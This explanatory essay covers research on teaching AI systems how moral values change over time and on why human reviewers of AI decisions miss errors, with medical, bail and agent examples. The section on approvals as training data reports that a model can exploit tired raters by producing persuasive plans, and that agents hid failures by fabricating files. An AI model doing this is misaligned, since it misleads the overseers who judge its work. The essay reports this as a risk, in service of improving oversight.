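AI models are usually given values by training them on people's preferences between pairs of answers, which builds in whatever those people fail to see. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should learn how moral views change, so that they don't simply preserve today's. Qiu also led the later lock-in study.

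The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers, legal documents and speeches. They trained two versions of the language model Llama 3 on the text from each of the nine centuries, which gave 18 models. Each model stands in for the people of its century. A set of 5,104 questions measures the models' values on 19 dimensions. One question asks whether a student who missed an assignment should accept the consequences or invent a family tragedy.

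ProgressGym sets an AI system three tasks, each moving forward a century at a time:

- In Follow, the system learns from each century's answers and should end up with similar values.
- In Predict, it gets the same information but scores higher for being close to later centuries.
- In Coevolve, influence runs both ways. The system learns from the simulated people, who then learn from the next century's model and from the system. The score depends on how close the people come to the values of later centuries.

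Qiu and colleagues compared systems that adopt each century's values with systems that project the trend. If one century scores −1 on a question and the next scores +1, a straight-line projection gives +3 for the century after that, a stronger preference in the same direction. The table shows results for direct preference optimisation, the more reliable of their two training methods. Each system builds on its version from the century before.

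| Task and maximum score | Adopt current values | Simple projection | More complex projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow (8) | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.68 |
| Predict (45) | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Coevolve (45) | 36.7 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

Projecting the trend did not help to predict later values. Systems that adopted current values scored slightly higher, even on the task designed to reward foresight. The complex projection did better on Coevolve, but a system that adopted current values scored almost as well (38.6) when trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. With that method, the complex projection did better on Follow and Predict, but the results were erratic, and in one case the Follow score fell to 0.58. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

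It is also doubtful how well the models stand in for people of the past. Llama 3 was trained on the modern internet before it was trained on anything medieval, and another modern model had cleaned the old texts and put them into modern English. When asked about God and the king, the thirteenth-century model answered that "in many monarchies" people consider the king God's appointee, which sounds more like a modern textbook than someone living under a medieval king. Qiu and colleagues accept that the models reflect historical values only to a limited extent. On some moral questions, the models for different centuries gave very similar answers, so a system could score well on those questions without tracking any change. The texts are also overwhelmingly in English, so even a perfect model of them would cover only part of the world's moral history.

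### Models that have read only old texts

The alternative is to train a model from scratch using only text written up to a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller one, TypewriterLM, built from texts published between 1700 and 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese.

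These models are less likely than ProgressGym's to contain information about how history turned out. Luo and colleagues tested this by measuring the probability each model assigned to short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Models with a historical cut-off assigned lower probabilities to events after it than to earlier ones, whereas a modern Llama model assigned about the same probability to events from all periods.

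Talkie still contains some later knowledge, including that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and some facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues suggest that such facts can come from misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. Old books are also hard to digitise. Conventional scanning software makes so many errors that models learn from its output only 30% as efficiently as from human transcriptions. Newer software sometimes inserts modern facts.

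Training the models to converse introduces more modern influence. Levine and colleagues took example conversations from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, but used the modern model Claude to judge talkie's answers. After this training, an earlier version answered in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues went further and required almost every word of the answers to come from a historical passage, though Claude wrote some of the questions.

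The output of a model with a 1913 cut-off doesn't represent the views of people in 1913. Most of TypewriterLM's training text dates from the nineteenth century, and nearly 98% of it comes from a collection of books in Harvard's libraries. Another 0.07% comes from the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, which preserve some ordinary people's speech. The model is also much weaker than current ones. It answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a modern model with about half as many parameters. If its output defended an injustice, the cause might be its sources or poor reasoning.

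Researchers could still use such models to test a method for finding moral errors, which would be impossible with a model that already knows which practices later generations rejected. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), one reason for building models with a cut-off is to find out whether they can predict or rediscover later ideas and social changes. Researchers could similarly apply the method to a model limited to texts from before 1750, and count how many of the practices it questioned were later rejected and how many were kept. None of these projects has tried this, and text from that period may be too scarce to train a capable model.

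### Whether the trend was progress

Predicting future values correctly would not show that those values were better. Qiu and colleagues' scoring is not neutral about the direction of moral progress, although they describe their approach as neutral. In Predict, a system that held the twenty-first-century model's values from the start would get full marks, even for any values that century has wrong.

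Trends can also lead to disaster. According to estimates from the SlaveVoyages database, ships carried about 1.9 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic in the seventeenth century and 6.5 million in the eighteenth. Extending those figures in a straight line gives 11.1 million for the nineteenth. The actual number was about 3.9 million, because governments banned the trade. These figures measure people's actions rather than their beliefs, but someone in 1800 who equated progress with the direction of change would have expected the trade to keep growing and called that an improvement.

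It isn't always clear which way a trend runs. A World Economic Forum (2019) article describes a study of virtue words, such as "honesty" and "kindness", which found that most of them became less common in books over the twentieth century. That could suggest moral decline, but Leach et al. (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals, and the environment*, looked at which words appear near each other and found the opposite. A system would have to choose a measure before projecting a trend.

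Projection also fails when people invent new moral ideas, which Qiu and colleagues regard as a fundamental problem for their approach. Talkie made a similar mistake about technology when asked to imagine 2026, describing a world of steamships and railways, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

Predictions of moral change can still be useful as prompts for argument. A forecast that later generations will condemn a present practice is a reason to examine the case against it, but people should judge that case on its merits. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson suggests a way to judge a moral change without assuming that later is better. She argues that power biases people's moral beliefs in their own favour, and that they correct this bias when the people they have excluded can challenge them. On this view, abolition was progress partly because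 it followed such challenges, including from people who had been enslaved. The loss of Black voting rights in the American South after 1877 was not progress on this view, even though it came later than the laws that had granted those rights, because it came about by silencing the people affected.

This standard is also a normative assumption, and someone who thought that enslaved people's opinions didn't matter would reject it. But a system can apply part of it without deciding what is right, by checking whom a practice harmed and whether the record includes their views. For example, it could flag that a plantation's accounts leave out the workers' views, before anyone uses the accounts as a guide to good management.

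## Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

Organisations often have a person approve an AI system's decisions, to catch errors the system learned from its record. In the wrist X-ray example, a doctor might confirm each of the program's readings before the patient goes home. This protects patients only if she notices the program's errors, and she may miss them for several reasons.

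If a program that checks X-rays for fractures has been right for months, a doctor may approve its "no fracture" reading without opening the image. This is complacency, which means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. She may also open the image and see a faint line, but dismiss it as a shadow because the program found no fracture. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Or she may study the image carefully and still miss a hairline crack, because she has lost the skill of recognising one after years of confirming the program's readings.

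Researchers differ on how to separate complacency from automation bias. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) associates automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice, such as an alarm that fails to sound. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on both and concludes that they overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. Loss of skill is easier to separate, because a doctor who can no longer recognize a fracture will miss it even when she looks carefully.

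### How a better system can let through more errors

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10% of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors. She catches 80 of the 100 errors, so 20 get through, or 2% of all decisions. The developer then halves the system's error rate to 5%. The reviewer now seldom finds anything wrong, checks less carefully and catches only 30% of the errors. She catches 15 of the 50, so 35 get through, or 3.5% of all decisions. In general,

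errors that get through = system's error rate × (1 − share of errors the reviewer catches)

She would have to keep catching at least 60% of the errors to hold the final error rate at 2%. Even the careless reviewer is better than none, since all 50 errors would get through without her. But these figures, though invented, show that an organisation can't work out how safe its decisions are from the system's accuracy alone.

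The reviewer would have trouble noticing the change, because she sees only the errors she catches. She finds 80 errors per 1,000 decisions at first and 15 later. The system's error rate seems to have fallen from 8% to 1.5%, although the true rate has only halved. Every error she misses makes the system look more reliable and gives her another reason to check less.

### Why people's attention fades

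*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described these problems in industrial plants, where operators watched over automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. It cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm should therefore watch for rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

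The half-hour limit may not apply directly to a doctor, who gets a new image every few minutes instead of watching one unchanging display. Another of Bainbridge's arguments applies more closely. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, then gives a person what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", checking that the system is doing the job well. The person can't follow every calculation in the time available and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If the company automated the job because human judgement wasn't good enough, that judgement is a poor test of the system.

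Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. For a doctor with a full waiting room, for example, rechecking images competes with seeing patients. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it.

Checking less can be sensible. Suppose a doctor needs five minutes to check an image properly. If the program misreads one image in ten, a doctor who catches every error will find one for every 50 minutes of checking. If it misreads one in 1,000, she will find one about every 83 hours. Unless a missed fracture does a great deal of harm, she may help more people by spending those hours with patients. But she will probably estimate how often the program fails from the errors she has caught, and that estimate will be too low if she has already been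 checking carelessly. She also gets to keep the time she saves by checking less, while it is a patient who is harmed if a fracture is missed.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

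| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how often a real product would mislead them. A product that was wrong on 12 images out of 40 might also make radiologists more cautious, in which case they could be even more likely to follow the rare mistakes of a better one.

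*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably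 larger.

Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice. Even a physician who spotted the errors, ignored the advice and worked alone would have scored lower than one who received correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study that did measure unaided accuracy. The 223 health professionals in that study were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check independently.

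In a similar trial in 2026, 72 AI-trained physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that physicians scored 7.6 points higher if they also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light rating each recommendation, though the range of plausible values was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. This suggests that some physicians knew enough to catch errors when prompted to look for them. But the traffic light, which combined ratings from three language models, may also have revealed which advice was wrong. The trial also had no group that worked without AI.

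People don't always defer to AI, however. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, so those with access must have either rejected or never obtained much of the help it could have given. They could consult the model as one resource among several, whereas the physicians in Pakistan were offered a recommendation for each case.

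### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people who could use an AI assistant but did not have to. They adapted questions from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen, many people would say the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p.

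In three experiments with 1,372 people, researchers secretly instructed an AI assistant to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Participants who had access to it consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without the assistant when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after it gave them a wrong answer. The pattern persisted when participants had to hurry, and when the researchers paid them for each correct answer and told them how they had done.

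Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgement. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over part of a task, as with a calculator. The accuracy figures don't establish that distinction, because someone who reasonably trusted a good assistant would also do worse when researchers had secretly made it fail. If accuracy rises 25 points when the assistant is right and falls 15 when it is wrong, consulting it raises average accuracy as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time (15 ÷ 40).

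The rise in confidence is more worrying for human review. Reviewers need some doubt about an answer to have a reason to check it, and the participants became more confident in wrong answers. However, they were solving puzzles for themselves, and someone whose job is to find another person's mistakes may be more suspicious of the answers.

### Losing the ability to check

Bainbridge argued that automation also takes away the practice reviewers need. Physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, and knowledge becomes harder to recall. An operator who once ran a plant well may, after years of monitoring, be as clumsy as a beginner. He also lacks a sense of what the plant has been doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must suddenly take over has no time for that. He usually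 takes over because something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal.

The first people to monitor an automated system may not show this problem, because most of them learned the work by doing it. Bainbridge warned that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. For example, a hospital might test its X-ray program with doctors who had read thousands of images without it, find that they caught most of its errors, and still rely on that result 20 years later, when its doctors have always had the program.

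*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from medical practice. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths called adenomas, some of which turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was switched on. The study covers only examinations without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months or so before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after.

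The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for both. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, and doctors found eight cancers in the second period compared with six in the first. The study therefore gives no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths, but these were too rare to rule that out.

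The study's main weakness is that it had no group of doctors who worked without the tool throughout, so some other change that winter might explain the decline. As The Decoder points out, it also covered only one AI system and highly experienced doctors. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for that long. They may instead have got used to waiting for the tool to mark growths and searched less actively, even when it was off. That would be closer to complacency than to loss of skill, and doctors could probably reverse it faster, but the detection rates alone can't distinguish between the two.

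Even if the whole decline was real, the tool might still benefit patients overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain and the 6-point loss are both accurate, a hospital that used the tool in more than about 43% of examinations (6.0 ÷ 14.1) would detect adenomas in more patients than if it had never adopted the tool. But the 8.1-point figure may be too high if doctors in those trials had already become worse at working without AI.

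A reviewer can also learn a system's mistakes. In three experiments reported in *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people did a simulated medical diagnosis task, some with help from a biased AI system. Those who had help followed the system's biased recommendations and kept making the same errors when they later did the task without it. The experiments don't show how long such a habit would last in a trained doctor. If it did last, switching off a faulty program would not immediately restore an independent check. Later decisions would also be recorded as unaided human judgements, even though the doctors had learned the error from the program.

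### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent that edits files or sends messages may stop and ask its user to approve a step. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agent designs weaken the abilities that such approval requires. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

Overseeing an agent is hard because a user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each action is accurate and safe and what it might lead to. To do this properly, she needs to follow the agent's plan, the tools it chooses and the steps it has already taken, but the agent produces this information faster than she can read it. After many requests for approval, she stops paying close attention to what she is approving, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Users also take shortcuts. Experienced software developers have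 treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it passed its automated tests.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time. As the agent takes over more of the work, the user gets less practice and becomes less able to judge the results, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language may never learn the language well enough to check the code.

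Users' own accounts and studies of developers show people struggling to keep up with agents. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. For that, the paper relies on research into other kinds of automation, users' reports of declining skills and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A more direct test would measure how many of an agent's errors the same people catch when they start supervising it and again a year later.

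Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. These are reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't rule it out. A programmer might learn to ignore an agent's harmless requests and look closely at any request to delete something.

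According to the paper, better explanations and logs would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because explanations can themselves be wrong and users seldom examine them in detail. Better logs also do little to help someone who is tired or doesn't understand the work.

### Errors that the reviewer shares

Even an alert, skilled reviewer who is suspicious of the program can approve its mistakes if she would have made them herself. The danger is greater when the program has learned from records of human decisions, because the reviewer often had the same teachers and textbooks as the people in the records. A paediatrician in 1970 who checked a program's advice to put infants to sleep on their fronts would have found nothing wrong with it. A second paediatrician would probably have agreed, and the hospital might have taken their agreement with the program as strong confirmation.

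Training a program to give the doctors' most common answer can make this worse, because it mainly removes the errors that a colleague would notice. Suppose a program makes 100 errors in 1,000 readings. Fifty are random slips, of which the reviewer catches 80%, and the other 50 are hairline cracks that she and the program both miss. She catches 40 errors and misses 60. Training the program on more doctors' decisions then reduces the slips to 10 but leaves all 50 missed cracks. She now catches eight errors and misses 52.

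The share of errors she catches has fallen from 40% to 13%, although she checks as carefully as before. The program is not nearly perfect and she has not become complacent, though an organisation that saw her finding fewer mistakes might conclude either. By concentrating harder, she could catch at most two more errors. Only outside evidence, such as return visits, could reveal the other 50.

Shared errors can also lead a reviewer to reject good advice. A program trained on return visits might recommend treating a wrist that looked healthy to every doctor, and the reviewer would overrule it as a false alarm. The reviewer would then reintroduce a mistake that the program had learned to avoid by training on outcomes.

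There is little direct evidence on how many errors get through human review for this reason. In the hiring experiments cited by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, people who followed the moderately biased system may have thought its decisions looked normal, or they may have seen the bias and deferred anyway.

### When approvals become training data

If a hospital stores the reviewer's approvals as correct answers, errors that she missed can enter the data used to train and test the next program. In the example where a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer corrects the 15 she catches and approves the other 985, including 35 that are wrong. The file holds 1,000 answers labelled "confirmed by a doctor", and a model trained on them will learn the 35 wrong answers as if they were right. If most of the 35 involve the same kind of hairline crack, they will form a consistent pattern that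 is easy to learn.

The same file also gives misleading test results. The old system agrees with 985 of the 1,000 labels, so it appears 98.5% accurate, although it is really 95% accurate. A perfect system would agree with the 950 decisions that were right from the start and the 15 that the doctor corrected, but disagree with the 35 errors she approved. It would score 96.5%, so the hospital would keep the old system because it seemed better.

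Before the doctor approved them, the 35 answers were only a program's output, and a later developer might have questioned them. Developers are less likely to question a label that names a doctor as its source, even if the doctor never opened the images. De-Arteaga and colleagues' method carried a similar risk, since it recorded experts' predicted verdicts as if they were observed outcomes. The hospital might not realise that it was making a similar substitution when it recorded the approvals.

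Mitchell and colleagues describe how training on approvals could also change a system's behaviour. If tired users tend to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, a model trained to win approval will produce more such plans, and users will see even less reason to examine them. The human rater becomes "the exploitable part of the reward channel", because the model can earn reward by persuading the rater without doing the task well. The paper cites research in which agents hid failures, for example by fabricating files. Training on careless approvals could reward an agent for hiding failures where users seldom look.

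Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop, and they don't document a deployed system in which it has happened. It would happen only if developers trained on approvals without checking them against anything else. If a company also recorded whether the agent's code later failed, it would have evidence that didn't depend on the user's attention. Likewise, the hospital could find some of its 35 errors from return visits if it didn't treat the doctor's approval as final.

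## When human review improves decisions, and how to keep it effective

A doctor who stops checking an X-ray program lets its errors through, but one who overrules it too readily can add more errors than she corrects. Suppose the program gets 100 of 1,000 readings wrong, and the doctor overrules 60 of those and 45 of the 900 correct ones. Her review reduces the errors from 100 to 85. The developer then improves the program so that it gets only 50 readings wrong. If she still overrules 60% of the wrong readings and 5% of the right ones, she corrects 30 errors and introduces about 48. That leaves about 68 errors, compared with the 50 the program would have made alone.

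An override, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation, can therefore add errors as well as remove them. Overrides reduce the total only if

share of wrong readings overruled × system's error rate > share of right readings overruled × (1 − system's error rate)

This doctor helps as long as the program's error rate is above about 7.7%. The calculation counts every error equally, though a missed fracture may be worse than an unnecessary plaster cast.

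*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, an algorithm alone, and people helped by the algorithm. People helped by the algorithm did best in only 16 of the articles.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges' overrides of algorithmic recommendations in a large American city, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges from 2016 to 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores from one to six and a recommendation to release or detain. The scores came from a simple points system, less elaborate than the model Kleinberg and colleagues built for New York. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

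A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to jail fewer people, even if she would rank the defendants' risk the same way. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again.

The judge had jailed some of those people, so nobody knew how they would have behaved. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift. The researchers took the defendants below a given score and plotted the share each judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended the line to where a judge would have released everyone, which gave an estimate of the misconduct rate for the whole group.

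At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had picked defendants at random. The journal version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), also gives the 90% figure.

The comparison with random choice is the less certain of the two. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if judges had released everyone. Out of 100 defendants, the 83 released account for 13.2 of those 14.7 cases (0.83 × 15.9). The other 1.5 would have come from the 17 in jail, a rate of about 9%. On these figures, the judges jailed people who were safer on average than those they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true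 figure were 15.7%, the rate among the jailed would be about 15%, nearly the same as among the released.

The result depends on extending the line. Without any assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, the share was at least 87%. It was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges might also have had aims other than preventing misconduct, although the law there forbids them to consider any. When the researchers grouped defendants by race, age, education and charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

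### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck does not explain all of the variation between judges, since those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones, so the researchers split the judges into those with a reasonable chance of beating the algorithm and those at least 90% likely to do worse. The stronger group had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm, and the weaker group had 3.5 points more.

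The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores, so telling judges to override more or less often would not make the weaker group perform like the stronger one. Experience, political party and legal training did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

To find the source of the difference, the researchers built a model of each group that imitated its decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically. The stronger judges did better than their model because they knew something useful that it left out. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so, as with Goldberg's psychologists, replacing them with a consistent model of themselves would have improved the decisions.

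Much of that extra information was in the report, though the algorithm did not use it. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, neither of which is a strong sign of risk. They gave less weight to informative warnings from court staff, such as a threat to a victim. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. After a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The stronger judges showed no clear change. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the stronger group put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

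The stronger judges were also 9.9 percentage points less likely to demand money as a condition of release and 12.8 points more likely to require supervision, and they ordered drug or alcohol conditions more often. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, some of these judges' advantage came from helping defendants rather than from predicting their behaviour better.

### Blame for a wrong decision

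Reviewers also consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a June 2011 Kentucky law that recommended that judges not demand money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could already see whether software rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high, and the method of calculating risk stayed the same. If judges used the software only for information, the recommendation should have made no difference.

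Among moderate-risk defendants close to the high-risk threshold, it raised the number released without money bail by 30–40%. That estimate accounts for judges who ignored the risk levels before the law required judges to consider them. Judges also became more lenient, by about 15 percentage points, towards people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about these people from the software's rating.

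Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced judges' liability. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake is visible only if she releases someone who then misbehaves. After the law passed, the legislature shared the blame for a release that went wrong. But Albright observed judges' decisions, not their motives, and some judges may simply have wanted to do what the legislature asked.

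The same incentive could discourage a doctor from overruling an X-ray program, because she can blame the program if she approves a wrong reading but is solely responsible if she overrules a correct one.

Changing a reviewer's incentives does not necessarily improve the results. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little effect on incarceration rates. This could be consistent with Albright's finding if many of the people spared money bail would have paid it. Albright (2024), an earlier version of the Kentucky paper, found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same risk score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that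 judges facing re-election were more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but defendant misconduct changed little.

### Algorithm aversion

Some people reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. In experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than an algorithm's. In later experiments by the same researchers, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

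A high override rate alone doesn't prove aversion to algorithms. The judges who rejected 54% of recommendations to detain may have disliked the algorithm, or they may have thought it recommended detaining too many people. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research that attributes some of judges' resistance to the organisations they work in.

Warning reviewers about one of these biases can worsen the other. If a hospital tells its doctors to be more suspicious of the X-ray program, they will probably overrule more of its readings, both wrong and right. Whether patients benefit depends on how well the doctors can tell the two apart.

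### What a useful reviewer needs

A reviewer can more easily tell a system's correct recommendations from its mistakes if she has information the system lacks. A doctor who presses the patient's wrist and asks where it hurts learns something the image doesn't show. The reviewer's errors also need to differ from the system's, or she will approve its mistakes.

Reviewers need feedback on their past overrides, but everyday work supplies only part of it. A judge may hear that someone she released against the algorithm's advice was arrested again, but she will never find out whether someone she jailed against its advice would have caused trouble. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular reports on released defendants who later committed misconduct, including facts the algorithm did not use. They did not test this idea, and judges would learn more from such reports about excessive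 leniency than about excessive caution.

Reviewers also need enough time. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), policy scholar Ben Green observes that people who oversee algorithms often have tight schedules and many cases. A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each. Reviewers need the authority to stop a decision, too. If a manager counts every override as a delay, a reviewer may approve a decision she doubts.

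### Judging first, or slowing down

A hospital can have its doctors record their own reading of an image before they see the program's. Each doctor then has to examine the image herself and cannot copy the program's reading. The hospital also gets a record of what she thought without help, which it can compare with later outcomes.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI system. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to request it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than simply showing the suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so users may press to have them removed.

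In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. People may become attached to an answer after writing it down. If so, judging first reduces some automation bias but makes reviewers more stubborn. Judging first also takes as much time as reading the image without the tool.

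An option that takes fewer resources is to withhold the system's advice in selected cases. McLaughlin and Spiess tested several versions of a hiring algorithm on people who each made 25 decisions about fictional applicants. The best version was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. People using it did better than both unaided people and any of the algorithms alone. The result may not carry over to managers who use a tool every day to assess real applicants.

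Prompts to think again, such as the traffic-light ratings that helped physicians spot ChatGPT's errors, take even less effort to add. But people may stop noticing a prompt that appears on every case.

### Planting known errors

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. After a screener flags or misses the weapon, the software reveals that it was fake. This gives screeners feedback and more weapons to find than they would otherwise see.

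The second effect matters because people miss more of what they rarely encounter. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Some evidence also comes from people who supervise automation. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that trainees who had experienced failures of a simulated control system checked it more thoroughly afterwards, although the training did not eliminate complacency.

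Planted errors also help estimate how many errors a reviewer misses. Suppose a doctor finds 15 errors in 1,000 of the program's readings. This could mean that the program is very good or that she is careless. If the hospital also planted 40 wrong readings and she caught 12 of them, her detection rate was 30%. The program then probably made about 50 real errors (15 ÷ 0.3), and she missed about 35 of them.

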